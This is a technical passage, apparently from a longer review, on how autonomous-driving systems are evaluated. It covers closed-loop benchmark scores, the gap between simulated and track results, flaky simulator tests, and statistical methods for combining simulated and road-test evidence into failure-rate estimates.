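The highest published scores on several of these benchmarks are from the end of November. *Argus* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.3 on the PAI track and 96.1 on the nuPlan track for the larger of its models, Argus+. Lao Siji's 90.7 comes from a different set of scenes, which its developers also used to choose their settings. Argus+ scored 52.2 on HUGSIM, slightly below the smaller Argus model's 53.6. Argus+ also scored 78.9 on NavSafe-∞, which *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*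 (2026) describes as a set of 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories.

Yin and colleagues also give the distance driven per at-fault collision or departure from the road, which ranks the results differently. Argus+ drove 2.84 km per failure on the PAI track and 2.00 km on the nuPlan track, where its score was higher. The nuPlan scenes are shorter, so there are fewer chances to fail in each one. On the nuPlan track, the version of DrivoR that scored 91.0 drove 0.63 km per failure, while the version that scored 90.5 drove 1.06 km.

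Replayed traffic still distorts these results. An early version of Argus, which did not yet use camera images, trained only in traffic made up of copies of itself. It scored 61.1 on the PAI track, partly because replayed cars, which don't react to it, hit it from behind. Further training used replayed traffic and included faster roads. This raised the PAI score to 89.3, while the HUGSIM score fell from 75.7 to 71.2. Some of the PAI gain probably comes from learning to avoid collisions with vehicles that don't react.

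The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Lao Siji has a hand-written rule that limits its speed behind other vehicles. Without it, scenes with an at-fault frontal collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's own standard controller can also help a model, because it often steers toward the next point on the route instead of following the model's steering. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the score of one well-known system, UniAD, fell from 53 to 20, while that of another, VAD, stayed at 52. A program that used no sensor data and drove toward the route point at a constant speed scored 49. They also found that the comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still.

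### Simulators that imagine the road

AlpaSim and HUGSIM show recorded streets from new angles. A world model instead generates the scene, using a neural network trained on driving video to produce the next camera images from the car's latest action. *DriveArena* (2024), an early example, tested UniAD on four routes.

World models can create situations that nobody recorded, but their mistakes are harder to spot because there is no original scene to compare with. For example, a cyclist might fade away as the car approaches. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the developers trained driving software inside a world model, then tested it in 1,000 NAVSIM scenes generated by the same kind of model. They report better safety and rule compliance. Although the test scenes were new to the software, some of the improvement may come from learning the simulator's quirks during training.

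*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a more limited use. A test starts with a recording of the seconds before a known failure, and the world model simulates what happens next to show whether the software fails again. This is useful for checking a repair. The developers also mention a check on real roads, in which internal test drivers reported that software trained in the simulator drove better, but they give no figures.

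The evidence from real roads is no stronger for the other benchmarks. Cao and colleagues say they don't claim any correlation between pseudo-simulation and real driving, and Yin and colleagues leave testing on camera data from deployed cars to later work.

### What a place on the leaderboard supports

A higher score is evidence that one system did better than another on those scenes, under that scoring rule and with that controller. Small leads aren't even evidence of that. When NAVSIM's developers trained the same system three times, its scores ranged from 83.3 to 84.4. All four camera-based designs they compared scored within that range. Results can also change when the scoring is corrected. In October 2026, NVIDIA found that AlpaSim was wrongly failing cars for leaving their route, and re-scored every entry in the competition.

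These scores can't be converted into crash rates. SparseDriveV2's collision score of 98.5 means that it caused a collision in at least 1.5% of its scenes. Taken literally, that would be a crash every four and a half minutes. The real rate could be far lower, because the scenes are unusually difficult and the system had to commit to each plan for 4 seconds, whereas a real car would replan several times a second. Even a figure corrected for both could be too low, since the benchmark doesn't count being hit from behind. A crash rate also depends on how often a car encounters each kind of situation, which the filtered scenes no longer reflect.

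## Repeating simulated tests on a track and in other simulators

A driving benchmark shows how a system performs in one simulator, but the same test may end differently in another simulator or with a real car. The difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one is called the reality gap. To find out whether it affects which tests the system passes, testers have to repeat simulated tests elsewhere and compare the results.

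### A pedestrian who hesitates

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. That version is too old for us to learn anything about today's systems from the results, but the experiment is still a clear example of how to compare simulated and track results.

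In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. They built a virtual copy of the site from laser scans and photographs, and simulated 1,294 random combinations of the three values. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car at that distance is almost touching it. About 2% of the runs were unsafe.

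The researchers then chose seven cases to stage on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed with settings close to those of failed cases, and two had passed with settings close only to those of other passing cases. The researchers left out some failures in which the pedestrian set off late, because these were harder to stage.

A motor pulled a jointed dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically, so somebody started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half day for about 25 runs.

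| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation (2 cases, 8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
| Passed in simulation (5 cases, 15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 63% of the runs of cases that had failed in simulation were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93% of the runs of cases that had passed were also safe. The two cases that had failed in simulation had the highest shares of unsafe runs. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, this would happen by chance one time in 21.

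In the one false pass, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, although the simulated distance had been 5.85 metres. The simulated distance was about the same in the two safest cases, so a wide margin in simulation did not guarantee a pass on the track.

### False passes and false failures

A false failure, in which the system fails in simulation but would pass in reality, mainly costs money. Engineers search for a fault that doesn't exist, and may delay a release or change software that was working. They can find the mistake by repeating the test with a real car. A false pass is worse for a safety claim because it hides a real danger, and engineers have no reason to repeat a test that the system appears to have passed.

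False passes can also outnumber the failures a simulator finds, because nearly all simulated runs pass. Suppose 980 of 1,000 cases pass and 20 fail, as in the GoMentum simulations, and the shares in the table apply to all of them. Then about 65 of the passes and 13 of the failures would be unsafe on the track. The simulator would miss five out of six unsafe cases, even though 93% of its passes were correct.

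The true share of false passes is probably lower than that, since the only false pass came from a case with settings close to those of failed cases. But the two safest cases had a total of five track runs, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passes are false, the researchers would have needed to repeat about 300 randomly chosen passes on the track without a failure. At their pace, this would have taken 12 half-days for this one type of scenario.

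Newer track tests with full-size cars do not always allow a comparison with simulated results. Liu and colleagues had too few resources to get comprehensive results from their Mcity track tests. Their simulated results are for Autoware, so they can't be compared with the Tesla's ten passes.

### Why the track results differed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the mismatches. GPS errors may have shifted the car's starting position, and the person with the timer may have started the dummy slightly early or late. The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one. Apollo also ran on a different computer in the car than in the simulations.

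To separate mistakes in staging from errors in the simulator, the researchers simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by about a metre on average, while the five simulations of each run differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. In all six unsafe track runs, the car broke the 2.5-metre limit by less than a metre, so an error of this size can easily change whether a test is judged safe.

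The track tests weren't repeatable either. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. One of the failed cases was unsafe in two of its four track runs. If a case is unsafe half the time in both environments, a single simulated run and a single real run will disagree half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. The three false failures in the table may therefore not be due to errors in the simulator. A fairer test would run each case many times in both environments and compare the failure probabilities.

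### One road in three simulators

Repeating a test in another simulator is much cheaper than repeating it on a track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two.

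One study used a search algorithm to find roads on which the systems failed. When the algorithm used only one simulator, 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the other simulators. When it ran every road in two simulators and favored roads on which the two simulators agreed, the share rose to 70%. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%. These figures are for driver assistance functions that only steer within a lane, so the rates for an ADS in traffic could be quite different.

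Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect. Lambertenghi and colleagues object that agreement between simulators doesn't show that they match reality. For example, if all three simulators gave the tyres too much grip, a driving system would pass many tests in all three that it would fail on a real road.

### Identical tests with different results

Even in a single simulator, a test may pass in one run and fail in the next. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are by running randomly generated tests ten times each. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did the same with the 220 scenarios of the Bench2Drive benchmark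 in CARLA and with 1,000 scenarios in a simpler simulator, MetaDrive.

| Study | Simulator | Driving system | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA | Built-in controller | 16% |
| | CARLA | Pylot | 6% |
| | CARLA | Transfuser | 40% |
| | BeamNG | Built-in driver | 74% |
| | BeamNG, empty single-lane road | Built-in driver | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA | TransFuser++ | 44% |
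| | MetaDrive | Built-in driver | 0.3% |

The two studies define flakiness differently. Amini and colleagues count a test as flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others, and the table gives their rate for whichever requirement varied most, such as staying in lane. Osikowicz and colleagues also count a test as flaky if the car has one collision in some runs and two in others. In both studies, the rate depends heavily on the simulator, the driving system and the traffic. Bench2Drive is so flaky in CARLA that chance may also explain some of the differences between systems' scores on it.

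Osikowicz and colleagues traced most of the variation in CARLA to the way it sets up a scene. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs meant to be identical differed within the first three sensor readings, and small differences then grew. In one motorway scenario, a car in the next lane sometimes got ahead of the test car before cutting in, which led to a severe collision that ended the test. In other runs, the other car was still behind when it cut in, and the test car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

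The driving software can also cause variation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of Apollo's failures were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo doesn't behave identically each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that a neural network's computing time and the delays between software components can vary enough to change a test's outcome. Delays also vary in the computers of real cars, so a simulator that removed all this variation could hide a real weakness.

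Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. Doing so can remove real failures from the results. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with impossible physics, in which the streets vanished from under the car. In 28 of the others, the runs went differently but looked like normal driving. In nine of those 28, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

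### Estimating a failure probability

Repeated runs reveal failures that a single run would miss. Amini and colleagues ran each random test of Pylot once and found 19 tests in which it failed to keep clear of other vehicles. When they ran each test ten times, they found 66 in which it failed at least once. This suggests that those 66 tests fail in about three runs out of ten on average.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. This is enough to detect a very flaky simulator, but it can't show that any particular scenario passes reliably, since ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%. Testers can save time by repeating only the tests whose results seem likely to vary. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this from one run, and it scored between 82%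 and 96% on a measure that combines missed and falsely flagged tests.

If one bad run is enough to fail a scenario, the result depends on how many times the tester runs it. Waymo kept the worst of five runs in its Chandler study. A system that crashes in 10% of the runs of a scenario has a 41% chance of crashing at least once in five runs and a 65% chance in ten. Keeping the worst run is cautious, which suits a safety claim, but it makes studies with different numbers of runs hard to compare. Estimating a failure probability for each scenario avoids this problem.

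To estimate an overall failure rate, however, testers should use their runs on new scenarios instead of repeating old ones. Let p be the failure probability of a randomly drawn scenario. If a tester draws m scenarios and runs each r times, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{m\,r}$$

Repeating each scenario more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while testing more scenarios also reduces the error from differences between scenarios. Suppose that one scenario in ten fails half the time and the others never fail, so the overall failure rate is 5%. With a budget of 1,000 runs, testing 1,000 scenarios once each estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 percentage points for testing 100 scenarios ten times each.

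Testers can also combine pass/fail results from several simulators, but they have to decide what to do when the simulators disagree. In an invented example, each of two simulators wrongly passes 20% of unsafe cases and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe cases that pass | Safe cases that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use one simulator | 20% | 10% |
| Fail only if both simulators fail | 36% | 1% |
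| Fail if either simulator fails | 4% | 19% |

To find faults worth fixing, Sorokin and colleagues count a test as failed only if it fails in both simulators. This saves engineers from investigating false failures but nearly doubles the false passes. For a safety claim, it makes more sense to require a pass in both simulators. Neither rule helps with errors that the simulators share.

### Where the gap comes from

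Artificial sensor data could make simulated results differ from real ones. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a safety test that uses photorealistic generated images, compares the paths that UniAD and VAD planned from real and generated images of the same 14 recorded scenes. The paths were about equally accurate with both, which is good evidence that the images were realistic enough for those scenes. But the comparison was open-loop, so it couldn't show whether small differences would build up once the system was steering. Paths planned from generated images also led to no more collisions than paths planned from real ones. If that carried over to closed-loop tests, the images would be more likely to cause false passes than false failures.

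Another approach is to leave out the images and simulate the mistakes that a perception system makes. A perception error model takes the true positions, speeds and types of the surrounding objects, W, and adds an error, E:

$$\hat W = W + E$$

The planner then acts on the perceived world, $\hat W$. This needs far less computing than generating images and running the real perception software on them. It is also more realistic than giving the planner exact positions, as nuPlan and the Michigan test do. But the errors in $\hat W$ have to resemble real ones. Perception gets worse with distance and when one object hides another, and it varies with an object's size and type.

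Errors also persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of its frames, at ten frames per second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second would be one in ten billion. But if each missed frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 39% of the runs of missed frames last a second or more, although the detector can still miss just 10% of frames overall. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision at GoMentum, a crash that a model with independent errors would almost never produce.

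Errors in the simulated vehicle matter most when the system has little room to spare. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12.1 metres, and one that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres. Delays have a similar effect, since a car at that speed travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Simulations run on a fast computer may miss delays that occur on the computer in the car.

A track test can reveal errors in the sensors, the vehicle and the timing, but it is much less useful for checking the simulated road users. The dummy at GoMentum moved as programmed, whether or not the car was about to hit it. A real pedestrian might have jumped back or waved the car on. Good agreement between simulation and track tests would therefore not show that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

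### Realistic simulators and reliable verdicts

Most research on the reality gap aims to make simulators more realistic. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap and the other 56 only measure it. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort most of the studies' measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use measurements from more than one family, and three use all four. While 107 studies compare sensor data or perception, only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

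The mapping covers only peer-reviewed studies in English from a single database, so it leaves out companies' internal comparisons. Still, it shows that the published evidence is weakest on test verdicts.

Better images or trajectories can't fill that gap. A difference between simulation and reality matters only if it changes what the driving system does, and changes it enough to turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers need evidence of both effects, and that even studies with several kinds of measurement don't necessarily provide it.

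In the cut-in at 11 metres, the reaction-time model in UN Regulation No. 157 avoids a crash by half a metre. A system with the same reactions would pass even if the other car's paint looked unrealistic, as long as it detected the car on time. But an extra delay of about 0.06 seconds would use up the half metre and cause a crash. Researchers have constructed perception errors that hardly affect a detector's standard quality scores but make the planner fail.

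Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend changing one feature of the simulation at a time to find which differences change the test result. They also call for collections of paired tests, in which the same software is run in the same scenario in simulation and in reality. Each collection should report all four combinations of pass and fail, and separate routine scenarios from borderline ones. These pairs would also help correct simulated results statistically and formally qualify simulators.

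How closely the verdicts must agree depends on how they are used. A simulator with many false failures can still help engineers find faults, because they can check each failure before acting on it. An authority that approves a system scenario by scenario needs few false passes, regardless of the number of false failures. In an estimate of the crash rate, the two kinds of error can cancel out. If 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios include ten false passes and ten false failures, the estimated rate is still correct.

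## Combining simulated and road results in one estimate

A developer may have tens of thousands of simulated runs but only a few hundred comparable road tests. Pooling them would let the simulator's errors dominate the combined estimate, while using only the road tests would discard the simulation data. Zhao and colleagues, from Warwick, City St George's and Chalmers universities, developed a simple statistical model that separates the errors of the two kinds of test.

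### Failure probability per scenario

The model is built on θ, the probability that the system fails in one scenario drawn at random from real driving. If D is the set of all concrete scenarios in the ODD and Op(x) describes how likely the car is to meet scenario x, then

$$\theta = \int_{D} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

I(x) is 1 if scenario x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the tester chooses. The formula assumes that a scenario always ends the same way. If results vary from run to run, as they often do in the CARLA simulator, I(x) should be the probability of failure in scenario x.

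A long drive, real or simulated, is roughly a series of scenarios drawn at random from Op. Zhao and colleagues call this mile-based testing. If the scenarios are independent and the system fails in k out of t, the likelihood of this result is θ^k(1−θ)^(t−k), and the simplest estimate of θ is k/t. In scenario-based testing, the tester decides how many tests to run for each logical scenario, and must weight the results by exposure when estimating θ.

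### Which kind of testing leaves the safer system

Testers also want to find faults and fix them. Suppose the system has a single fault, which causes a failure in a share q of all real scenarios, and that the developers remove it completely if any test reveals it. After t random scenarios, the chance that the fault is still there is (1−q)^t, so the expected failure probability is

$$E[\theta]_{\text{mile}} = q\,(1-q)^t$$

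In scenario-based testing, let t_i be the number of tests of logical scenario i, and d_i the chance that one of them reveals the fault. Then

$$E[\theta]_{\text{scenario}} = q \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

A camera fault, for example, might be equally easy to find in every logical scenario. For such faults, scenario-based testing is better whenever one of its tests is more likely than a random scenario to reveal the fault.

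Other faults affect only one logical scenario, k. If the tester divides the t tests equally among n logical scenarios and draws concrete scenarios within each in their natural proportions, scenario k gets t/n tests. Mile-based testing would give it about t × Op_k. Scenario-based testing therefore leaves the system safer than mile-based testing would if Op_k is less than 1/n, and less safe if Op_k is greater than 1/n.

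In the following invented example, there are 50 logical scenarios and 100,000 tests, and the fault initially causes 10 failures per million scenarios.

| Where the fault occurs | Share of all scenarios | Failure rate there | Expected failures per million after mile-based testing | After scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare logical scenario | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 3.7 | almost 0 |
| A common logical scenario | 20% | 1 in 20,000 | 3.7 | 9.0 |

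Mile-based testing does equally well in both cases, because it depends only on how often the fault causes a failure overall. Scenario-based testing almost certainly finds the fault in the rare situation but usually misses it in the common situation, which gets only 2,000 of the tests. A search algorithm could change this by finding failures within a logical scenario more often than random draws would.

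The model helps a tester choose a method but doesn't give a safety estimate, since nobody knows q in advance. It also assumes that a repair creates no new faults, which is doubtful for a neural network because retraining it to handle one situation can change how it behaves in others.

### Two sampling errors and one bias

Let θ^r be the true failure probability on the road and θ^s the true failure probability in the simulator. A tester knows neither and has only the estimates, marked with hats. The difference between the estimates has three parts:

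$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r)$$

The first part is the sampling error of the simulation, which shrinks with more simulated runs. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which shrinks only if the simulator is improved. The last part is the sampling error of the road tests, which shrinks only with more road tests.

Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its estimate is probably close to the road estimate. The tester sets a tolerance ε and an error probability α, and requires that

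$$P\left(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\right) > 1 - \alpha$$

They illustrate this with near misses, using a tolerance of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and a required probability of 95%.

| | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Difference in percentage points | Probability of being within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 1.15 | 83% |
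| With more simulated runs | the same | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 0.85 | 91% |
| With an improved simulator | the same | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | 0.5 | 95.1% |

The probabilities assume that the difference is normally distributed around the observed value. In the first comparison, the standard error of the difference is 0.88 percentage points, and the 500 road scenarios account for 86% of the variance, so more simulated runs would barely reduce the error. The second comparison gives a higher probability mainly because the simulated rate happened to rise. If that rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability from 83% to 84%, and an unlimited number of runs would have raised it to only 85%.

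The improved simulator only just passes, and would have failed with 57 near misses instead of 58. The numbers also aren't good evidence that it improved, because a difference as large as that between 45 and 58 near misses in 2,000 runs would arise by chance about one time in five.

### A narrow interval around the wrong quantity

After accepting the simulator, the tester in the example runs it 50,000 times and records 1,415 near misses. The estimated rate is 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. But this interval is for θ^s, the rate in the simulator, so it covers only the first of the three parts of the difference.

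The tolerance of 2 points is about 70% of the estimated rate and nearly 14 times the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. If the simulator's bias could be as large as the tolerance, the road rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval from 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated runs would then add very little. Zhao and colleagues note that the relative error often matters more than the absolute error in real safety cases.

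The tester could correct for the bias by adding the measured gap between the road and the simulator, 0.57 points, to the simulated estimate of 2.83. The result is 3.4, which is the road estimate again, with the same sampling error.

Crashes are much rarer than near misses. If the true crash probability is one in a million per scenario, 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones will almost certainly include no crashes. Both estimates will then be zero, and they would agree even if the simulator could not register a collision.

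Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that small samples will generally contain no failures when failures are rare, and that the test may then approve a simulator with a similar inaccuracy. A simulator that fails the test probably has a problem, or the road sample is unusual, but passing doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate. To establish accuracy, they would combine the test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it, but they leave this to future work. They would also repeat the comparison after release, when there are more road data.

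The tolerance also treats errors in both directions alike. In every comparison in the example, the system looks safer in simulation than on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the criterion to reflect that a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

### Control variates

Simulated runs add more information about performance on the road when some recreate scenarios that the car drove there. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these matched runs with control variates, a standard method for making an estimate more precise by using a second measurement that is easier to obtain and tends to rise and fall with the first.

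Let F_i be the road result in scenario i and G_i the simulated result in a copy of it, for n scenarios. The tester also simulates k other scenarios, with results G′_j. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j$$

The constant β sets how much the simulated results count. If the simulator is biased, the bias affects both simulated terms equally and cancels out, as long as both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution as real driving. With the best choice of β, and r as the correlation between the paired results, the variance is

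$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{CV}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)$$

As the number of simulated runs grows, the variance of the combined estimate approaches 1 − r² times the variance from road tests alone, where r is the correlation between the simulated and road results. A correlation of 0.9 can therefore reduce the variance by up to 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 can reduce it by only up to 25%.

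Suppose the tester in the near-miss example recreates the 500 road scenarios in the simulator. The simulator reproduces 12 of the 17 near misses and produces no others, so the simulated rate is 2.4% and its results have a correlation of 0.84 with the road results. The rate in the 50,000 other simulated runs is 2.83%, which suggests that the 500 road scenarios were slightly easier than average. The best β is 0.98, so the corrected road estimate is 3.4 + 0.98 × (2.83 − 2.4), or about 3.8%. Its standard error is 0.45 points, compared with 0.81 for the road tests alone. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 1,600 road scenarios for the same precision.

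The corrected estimate is well above the simulator's 2.83%. Its standard error is six times larger because it includes uncertainty about how simulated results relate to road results.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives through intersections, estimating the average closest distance to another vehicle. They had 138 real drives, each with a simulated copy, and 781 simulated drives with no real counterpart. The correlation between the real drives and their simulated copies was 0.995, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9% compared with using the 138 real drives alone. They would have needed 807 real drives to get the same variance without simulation.

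This is a favourable case because the simulator used the same driving software and reconstructed each scene from a recording of the same drive, and because every drive provides a closest distance. If the tester instead wants to estimate crashes and none of the 138 drives includes one, they can't estimate the correlation, the best β comes out as zero, and the method returns the road estimate of zero crashes.

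Even where failures occur, the simulated and real pass/fail results have to match scenario by scenario. In the pedestrian tests at GoMentum Station, the correlation between simulated and track results was about 0.6. If that held for randomly chosen scenarios, simulation could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 37%.

When the raw correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a neural network to predict the real result from several simulated measurements and features of the scene. They tested this on nuPlan, using open-loop results, which are easier to produce, to improve estimates of closed-loop ones. At intersections, the variance fell by up to 22% without the network and 35% with it. For a four-legged robot, the raw correlation was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed without the network. The network raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up some of the paired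 tests, so the variance fell by just 6%.

Testers often collect difficult scenarios instead of random ones, which breaks the method's main assumption. The method also estimates averages and may miss rare, dangerous behavior.

### Transfer importance sampling

A simulator that needs little computation can also help choose which tests to run in a better one. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller, 2022) used a two-dimensional simulator to choose tests for the three-dimensional simulator CARLA. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps into the road from behind an obstacle as a car approaches at about 6 m/s. The weather and time of day come from 8.5 years of weather records and pedestrian counts.

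They first ran about 200 tests in the 2D simulator and fitted a statistical model that predicts the probability of a collision, $\tilde P(x)$, for any scenario x. They then drew scenarios from the natural distribution and kept each one with probability $\tilde P(x)$, so they kept mostly dangerous ones. They ran these N scenarios in 3D and estimated the collision probability as

$$\hat\theta = \overline{P}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{y_i}{\tilde P(x_i)}$$

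where $\overline{P}$ is the average predicted probability in natural traffic and y_i is 1 if the 3D run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by $\tilde P$ corrects for the selection, as the weights do in the Michigan test.

The collision probability in 3D simulation was about 0.45%. The statistical model based on the first 2D simulator, which ran the car's real planning software, predicted 2.4%. The model based on the second, which used a simplified version of the car, predicted 26.4%. Used alone, the 2D simulators would have overestimated the risk by factors of 5 and 59, but using either one to choose which 3D tests to run led to an estimate close to the 3D figure.

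| How the 3D tests were chosen | 3D tests needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,326 | $100 |
| From earlier 3D tests | 1,318 | $29 |
| From 2D tests with the real planning software | 137 | $4 |
| From 2D tests with the simplified concept | 1,765 | $34 |

The researchers aimed for a 1% chance that the true risk was more than 50% above the estimate. With the real planning software as the guide, the method appeared to reach this after 137 tests. But after 495 tests, the upper confidence limit was about 30% below the true risk. In test 1,533, an unexpected collision suddenly raised both the estimate and its measured variance. The collision had a very large weight because the model had given that scenario a very low collision probability.

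About 70% of the 3D collisions happened between 7 and 9 p.m., when the low sun blinded the camera. The 2D simulators hardly captured this effect. A tester who stopped after 137 tests would have saved 96% of the cost but missed the collision that showed the reported precision was wrong.

The simplified concept predicted too many collisions, which made it an inefficient but more reliable guide. Its estimate converged steadily, but the total effort was somewhat higher than with earlier 3D tests as the guide. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest raising very small predicted probabilities to protect against surprises, although this would mean more uneventful tests, and they did not do it in their experiment.

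They also propose using 3D simulation to choose which tests to run on a track. At GoMentum's pace of about 25 runs per half-day, 137 tests would take nearly three days and 1,533 would take about a month.

If simulated and road results are only weakly related, control variates give an estimate barely better than one from the road tests alone, and the tester can see this from the correlation. Transfer importance sampling can instead give an estimate that looks precise but is too low.

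### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before the final tests, for instance from its design or earlier versions. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. It requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, but may be able to justify a partial statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000".

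Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that fits a partial statement of prior knowledge and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used a version of this method for automated vehicles, so that prior knowledge could reduce the amount of road testing without an optimistic bias.

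Suppose the assessor has confidence c that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value, p. The system then completes n scenarios without a failure. In the worst case, all the favourable probability sits exactly at ε and all the rest sits just above p, where a clean record is easiest to explain by luck. The assessor's confidence after the tests is then

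$$C = \frac{c\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{c\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-c)(1-p)^n}$$

With ε at one in 10,000 and p at one in 1,000, the conservative method needs about 3,270 failure-free scenarios to reach 95% confidence if c is 50%, 1,730 if c is 80%, and 830 if c is 90%. The rule of three, which uses no prior knowledge, requires about 3,000. A strong prior can therefore substantially reduce testing, but for a limit of one in a million the assessor would still need hundreds of thousands of scenarios or more, and would have to justify a prior about much rarer failures.

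*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to two sets of conditions. In its example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, the same increase as about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would give.

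Those confidence levels are too high to be the worst case under the stated conditions. The following prior meets all the conditions but gives 82.7% without the winter scenarios and 84.7% with them.

| Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
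| 10% | 0 | just above 1 in 1,000 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest using this kind of reasoning for simulated tests, once there is good evidence that the system is no worse on the road than in the simulator. Simulation then replaces winter, and the road replaces summer. The last row of the table becomes the case where the simulator never shows a failure, although the system fails too often on the road. This case becomes more probable as the number of failure-free simulated runs grows. After 10,000 such runs, the confidence under this prior falls to 76%, below the assessor's initial 80%. The assessor would first need evidence that rules out such a simulator to gain from a large number of simulated runs.

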